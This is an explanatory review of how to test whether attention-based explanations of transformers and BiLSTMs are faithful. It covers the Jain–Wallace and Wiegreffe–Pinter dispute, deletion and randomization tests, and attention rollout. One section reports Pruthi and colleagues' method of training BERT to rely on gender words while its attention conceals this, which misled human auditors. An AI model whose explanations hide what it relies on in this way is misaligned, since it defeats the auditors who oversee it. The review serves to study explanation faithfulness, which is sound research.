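# Testing whether attention-based explanations of transformers are faithful

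## What is an attention-based explanation, and what does it mean to test one?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, and mixes information between them through an operation called attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers. An attention-based explanation is a set of scores, one for each piece of the input, computed from the numbers inside this operation and meant to show which pieces the model relied on for a particular output. People usually view the scores as a heat map, with darker shading behind the words that score highest. Testing such an explanation means checking whether the highest-scoring words are the ones the model actually used. This is hard because nobody has an independent record of what the model used.

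### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Before text enters the network, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For example, "happy" may become "hap" and "py" (*Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an Oxford master's thesis, 2022). Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not take word order into account.

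A stack of layers updates these vectors step by step, and inside each layer several attention heads work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of trained weights, and so produces a query, a key and a value for each position. The thesis compares this to a search engine. The query describes the information that would be useful at one position, the key describes what each position has to offer, and the value is the content that gets passed along. To find out how well a query and a key match, the head takes their dot product and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. (Without the division, dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected of making training harder.) The softmax function then turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. With the queries,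 keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Suppose the input is "a fantastic movie" and the query at one position has scaled dot products of 0, 2 and 1 with the keys of the three words. Softmax raises e to each of these powers and divides each result by their sum, giving attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head's output at that position is 0.09 times the value of "a", plus 0.67 times the value of "fantastic", plus 0.24 times the value of "movie".

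The layer joins the outputs of its heads and adds the result to its input vector through what is called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with a residual connection of its own. Information about a token can therefore pass from one layer to the next at its own position without going through any attention weight, which matters for any attempt to explain the model using those weights.

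### Encoders and decoders

The two main forms of text transformer differ in which positions can attend to which. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, to its left and right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, the best-known encoder, to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning can then turn BERT into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The base-sized version has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

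BERT's input also contains special tokens, which are markers that aren't part of the text. [CLS] comes at the beginning, and [SEP] comes at the end and between two texts when there are two. Classifiers built on BERT usually feed the final vector at the [CLS] position to a small output layer, so that vector must contain all the information about the sentence that the output layer uses. RoBERTa, a close copy of BERT with more training data, works the same way. T5 has both an encoder and a decoder. For classification, the Oxford thesis used only the encoder and averaged the final vectors of all tokens, since T5 has no [CLS].

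Decoder models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama generate text one token at a time. They are trained to predict the next token, and they would learn nothing if they could already access it. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions. Only the last position has access to the whole input, so a classifier built on GPT-2 usually takes its answer from there.

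The mask also affects any heat map. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens each position can attend to. In a six-token sentence, the first token receives an average weight of 0.41 across the six positions and the last token receives 0.03. A heat map of those averages would show much more attention on the start of the sentence, even though the meaning of the words had no effect on the weights.

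### Why attention weights look like an explanation

When a classifier labels the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie" as positive, an attribution gives each token a score meant to express how much it contributed to that output. In models that process pictures, each image patch gets a score instead. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, write this as a relevance score R(xᵢ) for each input word xᵢ. Sarpong and Commey (2026) put it less formally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that begins with a user's question about a prediction: "which features mattered, and by how much?"

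Attention weights seem to answer that question without extra computation. If the classifier is a fine-tuned BERT, the output depends on the final [CLS] vector, and in the last layer each head assigns one weight from [CLS] to every token. If "fantastic" gets most of the weight and "it", "is" and "a" get next to none, the heat map looks just as a reader would expect. Part of the appeal is convenience, since attention provides one weight per input token and is easy to extract, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. A better reason is that a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts when the head computes the next representation of another. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) call attention "naturally interpretable" for this reason in *What Does BERT Look At?*

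That meaning holds only within one head in one layer. An attribution has to connect the input to the final output, which several things make difficult.

One obstacle is the number of weights. With its two special tokens the example sentence has eight tokens, so each head produces an 8 × 8 table of weights, and BERT's 144 heads produce 9,216 weights in total. These have to be reduced to eight scores, and attention rollout and related formulas are different proposed ways to do it. Another obstacle is depth. Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "movie" already contains information from "fantastic" and everything else that "movie" attended to in lower layers, so a high weight on that position in layer 12 need not mean that the word "movie" mattered. A head's output also depends on the value vectors. In the small calculation above, if the value vector of "fantastic" were close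 to zero, its weight of 0.67 would contribute almost nothing to the output.

Special tokens give a practical example of this last worry. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. If attention were even, a token that appears twice in a 128-token passage would get about 1/64 of it. They then measured how sensitive the model's training loss was to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing that attention made very little difference to the loss. They guess that a specialised head attends to [SEP] when its specialty doesn't apply, as when a head that links objects to their verbs reaches a word that is not an object. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), [CLS] and [SEP] still get a lot of attention after fine-tuning, though how much depends on the task.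 Anyone drawing a heat map must decide whether to show these tokens or drop them and rescale the rest, and the two pictures can look very different.

Such doubts led to an open dispute in 2019 with the paper *Attention is not Explanation*. Among other evidence, it printed a heat map of attention weights quite different from the original ones for a review beginning "fantastic movie". Using these weights changed the output by only 0.004.

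### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to arrive at its output. Asking whether an attention heat map makes sense tests its plausibility, so it can't settle whether the explanation is faithful.

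In the example sentence, a faithful explanation could be implausible, and a plausible one unfaithful. Suppose the word "such" appeared mostly in positive training reviews, and the classifier came to depend on it. A faithful attribution would then give "such" the highest score, and most readers would think the method was broken. A heat map that shaded "fantastic" darkest would look right to most readers but be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the actual basis of the prediction. They argue that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination in that case.

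People can't provide correct answers for testing faithfulness, as they can for most machine-learning tasks. They can label a review as positive or negative, and a program can compare the model's outputs with their labels. But when they mark the important words in a review, they record what persuades them, which may differ from what determined the model's output. If they already knew what determined it, they would not need the explanation. Human labels would be especially unhelpful when the model is wrong, which is often when someone most wants an explanation.

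This affects how to read the side-by-side examples common in attribution papers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) marks the top 10% of tokens that each of several methods selects in the same film reviews. In a positive review, the method Grad-ELLM selects "engrossing" and "never boring", while attention and gradient baselines match such phrases less consistently. This is good evidence of plausibility, but on faithfulness it mainly shows that the methods disagree, without establishing which of them, if any, is faithful.

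Measuring whether people find explanations helpful doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its predictions.

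One attribution method also can't be used as the standard for judging another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation runs from -1 to 1, where 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order.) They think the methods often disagree because they build in different assumptions, for instance about what it means for a word to be absent. The question of which method is correct may therefore have no answer until someone chooses a set of assumptions.

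### Three kinds of test

Only indirect evidence remains. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, and an experimenter can check the consequences of that claim.

A randomization test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, or trains a second model on shuffled labels, and then recomputes the attribution. If the attribution hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on what the model learned.

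A deletion test removes or masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the output changes. If "fantastic" contributed more than "is", deleting "fantastic" should lower the classifier's confidence more than deleting "is".

Experimenters usually don't know which words a model uses, so a planted-feature test creates a dataset for which they do. They shuffle the dataset's labels, so that the original words predict nothing, and add to each text one word that reveals its new label. A model that classifies these texts accurately must be using the added word, so a faithful attribution should rank that word first.

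Each test checks a different property that a faithful attribution ought to have, and a useless method could pass any one of them. A method that turns the model's weights into arbitrary token scores would pass the randomization test, because its scores change completely when the weights change. If the planted word always comes at the end, as it does in the Oxford thesis, a rule that gives the last word the top score will find it every time. The deletion test is harder to pass with such simple tricks, but deleting words may leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason rather than because an important word is gone.

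A single measurement also usually covers only part of faithfulness. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that an attribution must correctly show at least how much a token mattered and whether it pushed towards the output or against it. When the output for "the cast is fantastic but the film is dull" is "negative", the word "fantastic" may have a large effect but push against that output. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show the direction of a token's effect, and a test that compares only the sizes of effects would not detect this omission.

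A failed test therefore tends to be more informative than a passed one. One counterexample can show that a method is not faithful in general, but showing that it is faithful would require covering an enormous range of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think counterexamples have become too easy to find, since any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Researchers have been slow to work this out. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Researchers who did measure it typically used a single test, and their findings often could not be reconciled.

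## Do attention weights explain a model's prediction?

In 2019 several groups of researchers tested whether attention weights show which words a model relied on. Two of their papers have contradictory titles, but the results conflict much less. In the networks they studied, attention weights carried some information about which words mattered. But a high weight did not reliably indicate that a word affected the output, and a low weight did not show that it had no effect. Nearly all of these experiments used recurrent networks, an older design, so their findings apply only partly to transformers.

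### The networks in the dispute

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, after each word. The LSTM is a common type. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, reads the text once in each direction and joins the two hidden states at each position, so each position's vector can contain information from the whole text. In the models discussed here, a single attention layer assigns a weight to each of these vectors and computes their weighted average. A small output layer turns that average into a prediction.

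This setup seems well suited to attention-based explanation because it has one weight per word, with no layers and heads to combine, and almost no computation between the attention layer and the output. However, each weight applies to the vector at a word's position, and the BiLSTM may have mixed information from other words into that vector.

### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, one might expect them to agree with other measures of each word's importance, and one might expect different weights to produce a different output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*, using BiLSTMs trained on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They also included question answering and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model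 decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds when the word's input is slightly strengthened or weakened. Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when the word is removed. The comparison used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half for random rankings. Across all the datasets, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

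Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model with no LSTM. It processed each word separately before the attention layer, so each weight belonged to one word. The τ between its weights and gradients was about 0.65 on the same reviews and ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across all datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM blends the words together, so its weights no longer belong to single words even though a heat map shows them that way. They also worry that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But such noise should have lowered τ for both models, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

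Next they changed the attention weights of trained models and left everything else fixed. In one negative review, which the model scored at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the largest attention weight was on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the output was 0.006. The results were similar for many other texts, even some in which one word had a very high weight.

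They also searched for what they call adversarial attention, weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but hardly change the output. They allowed the output to change by up to 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets give no weight to the same word. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the review above, weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" produced the same output of 0.01.

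The one clear exception was the task of recognising diabetes in discharge summaries. Shuffling the weights there changed the output a lot, and the search found few alternative weights that gave nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these summaries are very strong signs of the disease, and the output drops when they get too little attention.

### Setting weights to zero

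In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They tested whether an attention weight shows how much the vector it multiplies matters to the output, not how much the original words matter. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The hierarchical models had one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, while the flat models had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer.

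In each test they set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the output layer. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink in a way that never happened during training. The vectors being averaged stayed the same, whereas deleting a word from the text would change them. The table gives results for the hierarchical recurrent network, as percentages of test texts.

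| Dataset | Only removing the highest weight changed the predicted class | Only removing a random weight did | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the highest attention weight clearly affected predictions more than removing a random one, so attention was informative. But in about nine in ten texts, removing the highest weight did not change the predicted class, even though these models usually weighted ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy may partly explain this. If several sentences of a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to identify the topic.

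Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and ranking by the product of gradient and weight. The attention ranking usually required fewer removals than the random one. The gradient ranking did better still. In every model with an encoder (a component, such as a recurrent network, that mixes information between words before attention), it required fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In many of the flat networks, the class changed only after a large fraction of the weights, which often numbered in the hundreds, had been removed.

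Some algebra shows how a large weight can have so little effect. For any one class, the output layer in effect assigns each position i a number sᵢ, and the score of the class depends on the attention-weighted average A of these numbers. Setting the weight αᵢ to zero and rescaling the rest changes the average by

αᵢ(A − sᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ)

The effect of removing a weight depends both on its size and on how far sᵢ is from the average, A. If the encoder has spread the same signal over every position, all the sᵢ are close to A, and removing even a weight of 0.8 changes almost nothing. The gradient reflects how strongly the vector at position i supports the predicted class, which the weight alone does not. This gives the gradient ranking a built-in advantage in a test that counts changes of the predicted class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance more loosely, as influence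 towards any class.

Their comparison of encoders fits this account. When they replaced the recurrent encoder of the flat networks with a convolutional one, which mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, it changed even sooner, and ranking by attention generally worked at least as well as ranking by gradient. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often worked better than either.

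### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on the same kind of BiLSTM, each addressing a gap they saw in the earlier work.

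Nobody had checked whether the models needed attention at all. If they don't, shuffling the weights should have little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained versions in which every position always had the same weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The score fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, which they dropped from further tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It also fell by less than 0.01 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, but they kept that dataset as a borderline case. A model that learned to manage with equal weights is a different model, so its success doesn't prove that the original made no use of its attention.

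Jain and Wallace also had no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar across models on SST but differed widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace had found some of their most divergent alternative weights on those summaries, so the large divergences there are less impressive than they first seemed.

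A third experiment tested whether the weights contain anything useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the BiLSTM's attention weights for each text, froze them, and used them to average the words in a much simpler network that processes each word on its own. They compared these weights with equal ones, with weights the simple network learned for itself, and with adversarial ones from the fourth experiment. These are the F1 scores of the simple network:

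| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets. Adversarial weights did much worse than the BiLSTM's on three of the four. On anemia they did as well, possibly because they diverged less from the BiLSTM's weights there. This is good evidence that attention picks out words that are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be useful for the task even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it for a particular text.

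In their fourth experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all texts. Training rewarded the model for matching the original model's outputs and for moving its attention weights away from the original ones. A setting called λ determined how much the second aim counted. On IMDB, one such model reached an average divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original. On diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. In general, for the same change in output, whole models could not move their attention as far as the text-by-text search could. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate. They also say that their own adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

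### A model that hides the word it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) raised a similar objection to the earlier papers in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. A few hundred weights can be set in infinitely many ways, so it is not surprising that several settings give the same output, and nobody would rely on weights that the model never produces. They asked the more practical question of whether a developer could train a model to use certain words while its attention weights make it appear not to.

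Their method adds a penalty, −λ log(1 − a), to the training objective, where a is the total attention on a list of "impermissible" words such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.". The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. In one task, the model used a short biography to classify someone as a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender even more predictive. A BERT classifier was 97.2% accurate with gender words and 95.0% without them. Training with the penalty reduced the average attention on gender words from 13.9% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

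That gap of two points leaves some doubt about how much the model used gender, but a second task gives clearer evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. Without the pronouns, BERT got 72.8% right. With the pronouns present and the penalty applied, it got 99.9% right while giving them less than 0.001% of its attention on average, down from 80.8% without the penalty. Checking each head separately could also mislead an auditor, because a version of the penalty that targets the head with the most attention on these words worked as well. The method was less successful with the BiLSTM on another task, judging a film review with an irrelevant sentence attached. Penalizing attention to the review lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy by about 16 points, though it barely lowered BERT's.

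They found two ways in which the simpler models did this. A BiLSTM can copy the information to neighbouring positions before attention is applied. When the researchers set the weights of all pronouns to exactly zero in a trained BiLSTM, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model that applies attention directly to word vectors cannot copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that they still affected the prediction when multiplied by tiny weights.

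A study with three graduate students tested whether manipulated attention weights could deceive people. The students saw 50 predictions from the surgeon-or-physician BiLSTM, with its attention shown as highlighting, and 50 from each of two manipulated versions. With the original weights, they thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With either kind of manipulated weights the figure was 0%, although all three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method made the students suspicious, because they often put nearly all the attention on one uninformative word. These weights got a trust score of 1.00 out of 4, compared with 2.67 for weights from the new method and 3.00 for the original ones. The study is very small, but the experiments on the models don't depend on it. Those experiments show that low attention on a word doesn't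 rule out that a model uses it if the developer had a reason to hide this, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such models.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) described the debate as still going on four years after it began. More experiments of the same kind might not have ended it, because the participants disagree about what an experiment has to show.

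Jain and Wallace's argument from adversarial attention works only if a faithful explanation is unique, or nearly so. If attention to "waste" and attention to "was" lead to the same output, they argue, the two words cannot both be responsible for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, not necessarily the only one.

Suppose the vectors at three positions contribute the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and the output depends on their weighted average. Putting all the weight on the middle position gives 3, and so does putting half on each of the outer ones. The output is identical even though the two sets of weights have the maximum divergence, since no position gets weight in both. If the model used the first set, only the middle vector entered its average, even though the second set would also have given 3. A typical IMDB review has 179 words, which allows far more sets of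 weights that give the same output.

In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model's attention was on Sandra's "garden", while the adversarial weights favoured John's. Since both words are "garden", it would be odd if the answer had changed. The existence of alternative weights is therefore weak evidence that the original weights misdescribe the averaging step. It is stronger evidence against the usual reading of a heat map, that the model gave this output because of the dark words and would have given another if it had attended elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it is reasonable to require a unique explanation under that reading, but not if the explanation only has to be plausible.

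The other disagreement is about whether an experimenter may change the weights without retraining the model. The answer depends on the experiment's purpose. To find out whether this model's output depended on a particular weight, an experimenter has to change that weight and keep the rest fixed, as Serrano and Smith did. Retraining would replace the model under study with another one. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection seems correct when the question is whether a model with equally good outputs could have a very different heat map, because answering it requires a model that produces such a map. Bastings and Filippova report that Grimsley and colleagues went further in 2020, arguing that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all because nobody can change attention in a deep network while keeping every other variable the same. This argument is stronger for a transformer, where a change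 in one layer alters the inputs of every layer above it, than for a network whose only attention layer feeds directly into the output layer.

### Is agreement with gradients evidence?

Jain and Wallace argued that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, and that this should worry people who rely on attention. They did not treat either measure as the ground truth.

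Bastings and Filippova draw a different conclusion from the comparison. If gradients are good enough to judge attention by, they argue, one might as well use the gradients. In most of these papers, the explanation is meant to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, apparently for a model developer. Input saliency methods (their name for gradients, leave-one-out and related techniques) exist for this purpose. These methods usually follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way. Convenience is not much of a reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova still see a use for attention where the goal is different, such as studying what individual heads do.

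Their argument is about which method should be the default, and it doesn't establish that saliency methods are faithful. They acknowledge that some of these methods are unreliable and that any list of word scores is a very narrow kind of explanation. Randomization tests on image models had already shown that several popular gradient-based methods produce nearly the same picture for trained and untrained networks.

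A direct challenge to agreement as a yardstick came from Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They compared attention with five more recent attribution methods on two sentiment datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs. One model was a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's. The other was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for which they used attention rollout. An earlier version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, gives the average values of Kendall's τ, leaving out pairs of methods that are close relatives:

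| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other methods among themselves | 0.43 | 0.11 |

In the BiLSTM, attention agrees with the other methods less than they agree with one another, much as Jain and Wallace found. In DistilBERT, attention rollout agrees with the other methods slightly more than they agree with one another. Anyone who takes agreement as a sign of quality would have to conclude either that rollout is no worse than the rest or that at most one of the six methods is good. Neely and colleagues instead reject agreement as a measure of quality. Even two methods that approximate the same quantity, the Shapley value from game theory, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 in DistilBERT.

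They also argue that a correlation over all tokens can be low even when methods agree on the tokens that matter. In one film-review sentence, nearly every method highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01 because the methods ranked the remaining words differently. They add that there may be no single correct ranking, since it can be unclear which of two contradictory words is more important.

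The 2022 paper's objection to the measure seems right, but its suggested replacement is less convincing. It recommends checking whether explanations match human intuition for the case at hand, possibly alongside other metrics, but a match with intuition shows plausibility. The 2021 version recommended diagnostic tests, which come closer to testing faithfulness.

### Do heat maps help people?

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran a much larger human study than Pruthi and colleagues, with 180 participants in nine groups. All groups saw the outputs of a network that identifies birds in photographs, and eight also saw explanations, each group from a different method. The researchers then measured how well participants could predict whether the network would be right. The five groups with heat maps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanations.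 Groups whose explanations were based on concepts such as stripes, or on what would have to change for the network to give another answer, did significantly better.

Despite what its title suggests, the study provides no data on attention weights. It used VGG-16, a convolutional network without the attention layers at issue here, and its five "attention" methods make heat maps from gradients, masking or internal activations. It also assumed, without testing, that the heat maps were faithful, and measured how useful they were to people. Serrano's (2024) dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, distinguishes such studies from tests of faithfulness. The study does suggest that a faithful heat map might still be of little help to the people looking at it.

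### What carries over to transformers

The case against attention in the BiLSTM is largely that the network mixes information between words, which every layer of a transformer also does. Pruthi and colleagues' results apply directly to transformers, because they trained both BERT and recurrent networks to hide their use of certain words, and BERT did this better.

Other findings are harder to apply to transformers. Serrano and Smith note that they didn't test multi-head attention or self-attention, and that lower layers of attention might work differently from the last one. The adversarial searches relied on the model having a single set of attention weights, followed only by an output layer. BERT has many sets of weights, which affect one another across layers, and none of the 2019 studies ran such a search on it.

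Transformers also depend on attention far more. Vashishth and colleagues argued in 2019 that text classification was the wrong task for this debate because attention matters little there. Bastings and Filippova summarise the evidence: random weights barely affect a text classifier, whereas equal weights badly damage a translation system. Neely and colleagues repeated the equal-weights check on both of their models, with these accuracies in percent:

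| Dataset | BiLSTM, equal weights | BiLSTM, learned weights | DistilBERT, equal weights | DistilBERT, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 66.7 | 59.9 | 77.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 80.4 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 87.1 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 82.9 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| IMDB (single reviews) | 87.4 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| SST-2 (single sentences) | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 84.2 |

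The BiLSTM performs almost as well without its learned attention weights on all of these tasks, including the sentence pairs, while DistilBERT loses up to 18 points. Some of that loss may come from forcing equal weights on a model pre-trained with ordinary attention. Even so, finding that scrambled attention makes little difference to a BiLSTM is no reason to expect the same of a transformer.

Attention weights may not be a faithful attribution even if a transformer needs them, because the model could use them to move information in ways that no list of word scores captures. The formula that combines the weights of many heads and layers into token scores may also cause a poor test result.

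## How do rollout, flow and gradient-times-attention turn attention into token scores?

Above the first layer of a transformer, attention weights connect positions that already mix information from several tokens. Attention rollout and attention flow trace these weights back to the input tokens. Gradient-times-attention methods also account for how each weight affects the chosen output.

### Why deeper weights don't belong to words

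Abnar and Zuidema (2020) demonstrate the problem with a small experiment in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They trained an encoder with six layers and eight heads to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model made its predictions from a [CLS] token and was 96% accurate.

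"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" estimated how much each token mattered by replacing it with an unknown-word marker and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. It then computed the rank correlation between these estimates and the attention weights of [CLS]. The correlation averaged 0.69 in layer 1, -0.11 to 0.20 in layers 2 to 5, and 0.29 in the last layer, whose weights people most often display. Above layer 3, the weights were also nearly uniform, probably because all the positions contained similar information by then.

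A made-up example shows how the last layer can mislead. Suppose a text has three tokens and a transformer has two layers with one head each. These are the attention weights in layer 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Position 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The classifier uses the final vector at position 1, where the layer 2 attention weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A heat map of layer 2 would therefore shade token 3 darkest. But in layer 1, position 3 had a weight of 0.8 on token 2, so much of what position 1 gets from position 3 comes from token 2.

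### Attention rollout

Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. To find how much of a token reaches the output, it multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds the products. Matrix multiplication does both steps at once.

The residual connections need a place in this calculation too. If V is the stack of vectors entering a layer and A is its attention matrix, averaged over heads, Abnar and Zuidema describe the layer's result as V + AV, which equals (I + A)V, where I is the identity matrix. They halve I + A so that each row again adds up to 1. For a model with L layers, rollout is the product

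(I + A_L)/2 × … × (I + A₂)/2 × (I + A₁)/2

and the token scores are the row for the position that the classifier uses.

In the example, the halved rows for layer 1 are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The halved first row for layer 2 is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Token 2 can reach the output through any of the three middle positions, so its score is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.360

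The same calculation gives 0.385 for token 1 and 0.255 for token 3. Token 2 now outranks token 3, which ranked first by raw weight.

Token 1 ranks first only because of the residual connections. If we multiply the attention matrices without adding the identity, the scores are 0.14, 0.64 and 0.22, so token 2 ranks first. The assumption that half of every vector comes from the residual connection is only a convention, but it can decide the ranking. In a real transformer, the share depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors involved, which rollout doesn't use. Averaging the heads is another simplification, since it gives a head that hardly affects the output as much weight as one that determines it.

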